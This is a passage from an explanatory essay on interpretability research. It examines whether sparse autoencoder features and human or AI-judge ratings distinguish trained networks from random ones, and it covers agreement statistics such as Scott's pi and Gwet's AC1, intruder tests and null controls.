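When all the activation is on "trainers", the entropy is 0. When it is split equally among four tokens, the entropy is log 4, or 2 in base 2. The values in the paper's examples all lie between 0 and 0.74, so the researchers evidently rescaled the measure.

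For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the paper prints 16 randomly drawn features per version, two from each of eight layers. Their averages are as follows.

| Version | Fuzzing score | Entropy, all eight layers | Entropy, layers 12 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Random, excluding embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Random, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Fresh noise | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

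Sixteen features are too few to draw a conclusion from a 0.02 gap in the score. The gap in entropy is much larger, and it agrees with the full results, in which entropy rose through the layers in the trained network but not in the random networks.

The fresh-noise features had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone doesn't make a feature meaningful. Only the trained network had features with both high entropy and a high score. In the random networks, features spread over more tokens tended to score lower. One of the trained network's high-entropy features, in layer 16, scored 0.96. Its printed examples include the numbers in "Seepromenade 5", "Hallenbadweg 4" and "Largo Augusto 8", so it seems to respond to house numbers in European addresses. The AI judge described it more loosely, as numbers that serve as identifiers.

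Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary, and it can miss features that depend on context. For example, a trained feature in layer 8 responded to "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development". If the feature does not activate on the word in other phrases, it depends on context, but its entropy would still be low because nearly all its activation falls on one token.

### Dictionaries with random parts

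*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Anton Korznikov and colleagues, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each active feature contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The researchers compared normal training with three restricted variants:

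| Variant | Restriction | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | directions stay at random values | the encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | directions stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of random starting values | the encoder, and the directions within the limit |
| Frozen encoder | encoder weights stay at random values | the activation thresholds and the decoder |

The main experiments used a middle layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. For each variant, GPT-4o-mini described 200 random features, using up to 15 top-activating texts for each. It then sorted 100 new texts per feature, half of which activated the feature. With one common autoencoder design, normal training scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88. The abstract reports a score of 0.87 for the restricted variants. With the frozen encoder, about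 30% of features scored above 0.7.

The researchers reasonably conclude that a high score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, but the match between 0.88 and 0.90 comes from the variant with the most freedom. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with three units, a feature that starts at (1, 0, 0) may move as far as (0.8, 0, 0.6), which is a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a turn of about 37 degrees.

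This leaves a lot of freedom in a large space. Gemma's layer has 2,304 dimensions, so the similarity between a random direction and any particular concept is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. If training turns the feature as far as it can towards the concept, the new direction is roughly 0.8 × (the random start) + 0.6 × (the concept). Its similarity to the concept is then about 0.6, some thirty times that of the random start.

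Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any allowed direction reaching a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and argue that the soft-frozen features can't line up with particular concepts except by luck. The calculation assumes that the concept must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to a starting direction. It doesn't rule out a feature having a similarity of 0.6 to the concept, which might be enough to pick out texts about it. They also tried stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95 and reported small losses on two other tests, but gave no AI-judge scores for these limits.

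The encoder matters even more for this score, because an AI judge sees only the texts that activate a feature, and the encoder determines which texts those are. In both decoder variants, training can adjust the encoder freely, so a feature with a random decoder direction can still activate on a well-chosen set of texts.

The frozen encoder is therefore the closest equivalent to the random directions in the 2013 image study and the BERT study. Each feature responds to tokens that lie far enough along a random direction. On average, 160 of the 73,728 features are active on a token, so a typical feature is active on about one token in 460, those furthest along its direction. As in the earlier calculation with clusters, such tokens may well have something in common.

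A score of 0.7 is also modest. A judge who knew the answer for 40% of the texts and guessed the rest would get 0.7, while one who knew 80% would get 0.90. Most random directions failed to reach even 0.7, whereas both BERT annotators saw a pattern for 82% of theirs. The networks and methods differ, but a stricter test probably explains part of the gap.

Other evidence weakens the claim that the random variants match normal training. The AI-judge scores come from a single run, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites an audit that found such scores too noisy for reliable comparisons on one run. The restricted autoencoders were also clearly worse at reconstructing the activations. The soft-frozen decoder explained 79% of their variance and the frozen encoder 48%, compared with 85% after normal training. The survey also cites an experiment on how GPT-2 chooses the right name to complete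 a sentence. Researchers tried to control the choice by editing a few features, and a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

### Illusions or real structure in the text

One explanation of the high scores is that the descriptions are illusions, like the faces people see in noise. Some descriptions of random features look wrong. One feature of a random network scored 0.95 with the description "polite expressions of gratitude", but its printed examples include the French "Parcourez" and the English "couple", which share only the letters "cou". The description may fit other texts that the paper doesn't print, or the judge may not have needed it. If the judge sees several passages at once and the same fragment is marked in most of them, it can pick out the odd ones without any description, much as people in the image tests scored points by elimination. Scoring the same passages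 with another feature's description would show how often this happens.

Illusions can't be the main explanation, though. Llama also described the features in the fresh-noise version, mostly with vague lists of prepositions, articles and occasional nouns, but those descriptions scored at chance on new texts. The prediction step therefore catches descriptions of patterns that don't exist. When a feature of a random network passes, its texts usually do have something in common. For example, the judge correctly wrote that one such feature responds to the word "vegetables".

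A random network can preserve this kind of pattern for a simple reason. Suppose that the input has the form x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … from the superposition hypothesis, with nearly all the weights zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + ….

The directions have changed, but the weights on them are the same, and most are still zero. An autoencoder can search for the new directions in the same way as the old ones. In a language model, the most obvious feature to find is the token itself, since every occurrence of "vegetables" starts with the same embedding.

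Real networks also apply functions such as ReLU between these multiplications, so Heap and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial examples. Data with this sparse structure mostly kept it after passing through a random two-layer network. The random network also made some inputs look sparser, so part of the structure may come from the network's design. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

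The evidence suggests that most of the descriptions are true. They describe regularities in the text that survive in a network with random weights, so a high score should not be taken as evidence that training produced the feature. The paper's earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, fits this explanation well. The later title is about a problem with the scores.

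The frozen dictionaries need a slightly different explanation because the network underneath them is trained. The patterns a random encoder finds could come from the text or from how training arranged the activations, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Tests with known right answers can show what training adds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an attempt to reconstruct the positions of chess pieces from the dictionary features of networks that take lists of moves as input. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best dictionaries scored 0.85 for a trained network and 0.01 for a random one of the same design. A move list doesn't state the position, so a network has to compute it. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because rare words already match meaningful concepts, while a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need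 not be rare.

### Why one layer and many layers gave different results

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer network with a version whose weights were shuffled, and concluded that training adds structure that the text alone doesn't provide. The AI judge's scores also differed between the two versions. The Pythia results seem to contradict this, but the two studies partly address different questions. In the large Pythia networks, the average score hardly differs between the trained and random versions, but the kinds of feature do, and the 2023 conclusion was largely about the kinds of feature.

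The scores may differ because the dictionaries differ in size. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The 2023 dictionary had 4,096 features, too few for every token to have its own, whereas the dictionaries for the largest Pythia model had about 262,000. A feature that has to cover several unrelated tokens is harder to describe. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that scores rose with model size because features in larger dictionaries are more specific.

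The number of features is probably not the whole explanation. For the one-billion-parameter model, they also trained a dictionary with only twice as many features as the layer has dimensions (again 4,096 features), and its scores were similar.

The choice of activations may also matter. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of neurons, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, a running total that starts with the token's embedding. The embedding remains part of that total even if later layers add only random numbers. A random layer of neurons mixes the embedding with other information before applying ReLU. Varying depth, activations and dictionary size one at a time could show which of them matters.

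### What would change with human raters

Neither study had people rate or predict anything. Heap and colleagues used Llama for every score, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* involved no human subjects, according to its checklist. The small studies in which model judges and people agreed used features from trained networks, so we can't infer from them whether the two would agree about features from random networks or dictionaries.

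Some of the results with Llama should also hold for people. If all the texts that activate a feature contain "vegetables", a person will see that as easily as Llama does and will predict new cases correctly. People should therefore do well on many features of random networks, even in tests with right answers, such as picking the odd text out. Their success would show that the feature has a recognizable pattern, but not that training produced it.

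Ratings could be more misleading if raters don't have to make predictions. The AI judge's descriptions of fresh-noise features failed only when the judge had to apply them to new texts, and a person who reads ten texts for a feature and rates how clear their theme is wouldn't have to do this. In the BERT study, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the sets of random sentences, so people would probably rate some fresh-noise features as interpretable. But a person might do better than the AI judge with the "trainers" feature, by noticing that the word means coaches in one text and shoes in another and concluding that the feature tracks a spelling. A rating form with a question about this might separate trained from random networks where the average score did not.

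The closest thing to a human comparison is an appendix in which Korznikov and colleagues show features from trained autoencoders beside features from autoencoders with random weights, both for the image network CLIP. For each feature, they show photographs that activate it at four levels, from the strongest to fairly weak. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 look clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 are ambiguous. These are the researchers' own impressions, and the appendix reports no blinded ratings.

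## How much a human interpretability rating proves

People have judged random directions to be as interpretable as neurons, and AI judges have scored features of untrained networks as highly as features of trained ones. A good rating can still be evidence for a claim about a network, but how strong that evidence is depends on how much more often people give good ratings when the claim is true than when it is false.

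### What a verdict of "there is a pattern" is worth

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of belief:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

In the BERT study, both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Their agreement is therefore evidence favouring a neuron's top sentences over random sentences by about 5.8 to 1 (0.80/0.138), but it is almost no evidence for a neuron over a random direction, at about 1 to 1 (0.80/0.82).

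Suppose a coin toss decides whether you get a neuron's top ten sentences or ten random ones. If two annotators see a pattern, the probability that you have the neuron's sentences rises from 50% to 85%. If the coin instead decides between the top ten sentences for a neuron and those for a random direction, the same verdict leaves the probability at 49%, because annotators see a pattern about equally often in both. A researcher labelling a neuron already knows that the sentences came from the top of a ranking, so only the second comparison bears on whether the neuron is special.

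Both ratios come from small samples. The 95% interval is about 2.3 to 15 for the ratio of 5.8, and about 0.8 to 1.3 for the comparison with random directions. Even at 1.3, the verdict would raise a probability of 50% only to 56%.

More annotators or finer ratings would not obviously help. One annotator's "yes" gives odds of about 2.6 to 1 against the sentences being random, and a second "yes" raises that to 5.8 to 1, but neither separates neurons from random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how many of the ten sentences fitted each pattern. The average was 6.8 for neurons, 6.9 for random directions and 5.1 for random sentences, so the size of a pattern doesn't separate neurons from random directions either.

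### Agreement corrected for chance

Researchers often defend ratings by reporting that the raters agreed. Raters agree to some extent by luck, and Scott's π, a measure from 1955, removes that part:

π = (Aₒ − Aₑ)/(1 − Aₑ).

Aₒ is the observed agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. Aₑ is the agreement expected if both answered at random but kept the same overall mix of answers. For a yes-or-no question with a share q of "yes" answers, Aₑ = q² + (1 − q)². A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means no more agreement than chance. Cohen's kappa is nearly the same but uses each rater's own share of "yes" answers. Scott's π pools the raters' answers, which suits the BERT study because six people shared the work.

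For neurons, the annotators agreed on 23 of 25 sets, so Aₒ = 0.92. Of their 50 verdicts, 42 were "yes", so q = 0.84 and Aₑ = 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. This gives π = (0.92 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or about 0.70.

| Sentences | Observed agreement | "Yes" verdicts | Agreement expected by chance | Scott's π | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 92% | 84% | 73% | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Random directions | 82% | 91% | 83% | −0.10 | 0.78 |
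| Random sentences | 62% | 33% | 56% | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The 0.14 for random sentences is what you would expect if people find accidental patterns independently of one another. The gap between 0.70 and −0.10 is not strong evidence that neurons have clearer meanings than random directions.

The gap comes from three neurons for which both annotators said "no". If both had said "yes" for those three, they would still have agreed 92% of the time, but π would have dropped to −0.04. For random directions, the annotators never both said "no" to the same set. Changing one set from two "yes" verdicts to two "no" verdicts would have raised π from −0.10 to 0.15. When nearly every verdict is "yes", chance alone produces a lot of agreement, and π depends on whether the few "no" verdicts fall on the same sets.

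This problem is well known outside interpretability. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) describes a case where 95% of items belong to one category, so observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* covers the pattern seen for random directions, where raters agree only on one of the two answers and kappa is negative.

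Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, where three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether the trial had randomized individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the answers were "individuals". The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04. The paper recommends replacing kappa with Gwet's AC1, which has the same form but, for two categories, sets the expected agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the proportion of answers in one category. The expected agreement therefore falls as the answers become more lopsided. The evaluators' AC1 was 0.88.

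AC1 makes sense for the trials, since few trials randomize communities and the evaluators were probably right to say "individuals" almost every time. But for interpretability ratings, a high AC1 can mean either that most patterns were obvious or that both people say "yes" to nearly everything, and the study needed to find out which. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 91% of sets without reading them would get an AC1 of 0.80, and the annotators got 0.78 for random directions.

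The practical remedy is to include sets for which the right answer is "no". If blinded raters then say "yes" about half the time, π becomes informative.

### Correcting a score for guesses

The earlier correction for guessing on forced-choice tests assumed a chance level of 50%. For a score p and any chance level c, the share of trials in which people know the answer is

k = (p − c)/(1 − c),

which has the same form as Scott's π. For people who can answer by elimination, Colin and colleagues measured a chance level of 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

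| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 83% | 80% |
| Corrected with an assumed chance level of 50% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Raw score minus the measured chance level | 23 points | 26 points |
| Corrected with the measured chance level | 0.575 | 0.569 |

The reversal that Colin and colleagues reported comes from subtracting the chance levels, which favours the network with the lower one. ViT-B/32 had 46 points to gain above chance and ResNet-50 only 40. The full correction, which also divides by the points available, puts both networks at about 0.57. The intervals around the two chance levels alone allow values from about 0.55 to 0.59 for either network.

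The tie also depends on the correction's assumption that understanding a unit and being able to eliminate the wrong answer are independent. ResNet-50's figures imply that participants solved 66% of trials by understanding or elimination, and could have solved 20% by elimination. For ViT-B/32 the shares are 60% and 7%. If people understood the unit in every trial they could also have solved by elimination, understanding accounts for 66% of trials for ResNet-50 and 60% for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 leads. If they never understood the unit in those trials, the shares are 46% and 53%, and ViT-B/32 leads, as it does with plain subtraction. Nobody has measured the overlap, which is another reason, besides sampling error, not to rank the two networks.

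### Intruder tests

Another way to test for a shared theme is to add an item that doesn't belong and ask people to find it. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced this test for topic models, programs that sort the words of a large text collection into topics. Before then, researchers had usually judged a topic by listing its most probable words and noting that they made sense.

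Chang and colleagues showed people six words in random order. Five were the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people couldn't pick it out just because it was rare. Most people quickly see that apple is the intruder among dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. They can only guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, and a guess is right one time in six. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

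In a companion task, people saw the title and opening of a document alongside four topics, and picked the topic that the model had not assigned to it. The study used three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 or 150 topics, on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. Eight online workers did each task. The kind of model that usually did best on the standard measure of quality, predicting unseen documents, had the topics that people found least coherent.

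One topic included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic, so their score was close to zero despite their high agreement. If they had been asked to name the topic, they would probably have written "politics" and ignored "taxis", and their agreement would have looked like evidence for the label.

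Paulo and Belrose, who adapted the test to dictionary features, also tried a variant in the 2025 version of their paper in which all five texts activate the feature, but one, the intruder, does so at a different strength. If a feature means the same thing at every strength, a judge should do no better than the 20% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest tenth, so for many features the weak examples look different from the strong ones.

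An intruder test needs its own baseline, because the genuine items may resemble one another in ways that have little to do with meaning. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the test to a model of protein structure, using short stretches of protein in place of texts. The AI judge found the intruder 34.3% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing, but part of that lead came from trials where the position of the marks gave the intruder away. On the other trials, a simple rule based only on which amino acids were present scored 37.1%, more than the judge. Measured against that rule, the judge's score is no evidence that it understood the features.

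The same study found that the supposed intruder activated the feature in 5.8% of trials, so the answer scored as correct was wrong. For one feature this happened in 22 of 24 trials, enough to push it below the cut-off for interpretability.

### What each null control rules out

A null control provides an appropriate chance level. Experiments on units and features have used four such controls, each addressing a different objection.

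| Control | What it leaves unchanged | Explanation it can rule out | Result when researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn items | the raters and the dataset | the raters imagine themes, or the dataset is so narrow that any ten items look alike | BERT annotators saw patterns in 14% of random sets, against 80% for neurons |
| Random directions | the trained network, the dataset and the ranking | the themes come from how inputs cluster in activation space | 82% for random directions in BERT, against 80% for neurons |
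| Random weights | the dataset and the network's design | the themes survive in any network of that design, trained or not | an AI judge scored features of random Pythia networks about as high as trained ones |
| Uninformative references | the query images and the weakly activating images | people find the answer by elimination | 60.0% for ResNet-50, against 83% with informative images |

A control rules out the explanation it tests only if the real unit scores clearly higher. If they tie, that explanation could account for the whole result, though it need not. Random directions are harder to beat than random items, because raters can imagine themes in a random direction's top examples too. Beating a network with random weights doesn't show whether units are special, since random directions in the trained network might also beat it.

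*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that every interpretability claim should be tested against such a control, and lists less demanding ones for computational methods. Researchers can randomize one block of layers, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use a checkpoint saved partway through training. The paper calls it a "dead salmon" when a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still returns an explanation.

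One set of experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random versions. The other layers may still hold the information, since much of it is in the words themselves and the comparison measures only what training added.

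The test behind these results is simple. Apply the method to the real network and to B random ones, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random results at least as good as the real one)/(B + 1).

A small p-value means that random networks rarely do as well as the network being tested. With twenty random networks, the p-value can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

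The formula also works for human ratings. Both BERT annotators saw a pattern in 27 of the 33 random directions, so a neuron in which they both saw one has p = 28/34, or 0.82. They both saw a pattern in 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences, which gives p = 5/30, or 0.17. The BERT study can show that neurons as a group differ from random sentences, but a pattern seen by both annotators isn't enough to show that an individual neuron does.

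If a researcher labelled all 768 neurons and tested each label at p < 0.05, about 38 would pass by chance. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and meeting it would take more than 15,000 controls, too many for any panel of raters to read. Human studies are better suited to comparing groups of units or to checking a few labels on new data.

Statistics also can't distinguish between labels that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability and treats it as deeper than false positives. If a unit's top photographs all show white dogs, then "dog", "white" and "pale fur" all fit, even if a thousand raters agree on "white dogs". Testing the unit on photographs of brown dogs and white cats would narrow the choice. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that remain rather than picking one arbitrarily.

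### The case for claims that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) object to ratings and visualizations on broader grounds. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they argue that the field relies too much on intuition, and that inspecting pictures can work as a "Rorschach test" that confirms what a researcher already believes. They advise researchers to be more suspicious of a picture the more intuitive it feels.

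Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that several methods for making these maps produced almost the same map after the network's weights had been replaced with random ones. Many maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People notice edges too, so the maps looked right whether or not they depended on what the network had learned.

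Leavitt and Morcos build up a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing, in four steps. The first version, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function", is too vague to test. The second, "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons", is testable, but finding some proves little without knowing how many would turn up by chance. The third predicts that switching off selective neurons will lower accuracy. The fourth and strongest predicts that switching off neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a combined direction should lower accuracy more.

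A human rating can show that a unit's inputs have a theme and, with good controls, that the theme is unusual, but it can't show that the network uses the unit. Leavitt and Morcos cite a neuron that clearly tracks whether a text is positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Some such results have been attributed to redundancy, meaning that other units carry the same information, so even a removal experiment can mislead.

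### Looking as a way to form hypotheses

Both critiques accept that researchers need a hypothesis before they can test one, and that looking at units and visualizations is a good way to form one. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step", and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements.

Looking at units and visualizations can be useful even when most of the resulting labels are wrong, as long as it beats guessing and someone then tests the labels on new data. Suppose the test accepts 80% of correct labels and 5% of wrong ones. If only 10% of 200 labels are correct, the test accepts 16 correct and 9 wrong labels, so 64% of the accepted labels are right. If looking raises the share of correct labels to 40%, the test accepts 64 correct and 6 wrong labels, so 91% of the accepted labels are right.

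A label needs to be tested on new data, because it can fit the examples that suggested it and still fail on others. In a 2009 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, students explained five words perfectly and then did no better than guessing on a hundred others.

A visualization can also lead researchers toward the wrong explanation. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to images of random static. Feature visualization might produce a plain grey square for it, because grey is the average of all such images. But because an image has thousands of pixels, practically no sample of static comes close to uniform grey. Someone who saw the square would propose "grey surfaces", the test would reject that label, and they might never consider "static".

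How much testing a rating needs therefore depends on what researchers conclude from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts studies of what people understand. Researchers who report a forced-choice score of 80% as a measure of how much people learn from nine photographs need to correct for guessing and elimination, but they don't need a comparison with random directions. They do need that comparison if they report the score as evidence that a network stores its concepts in single units.
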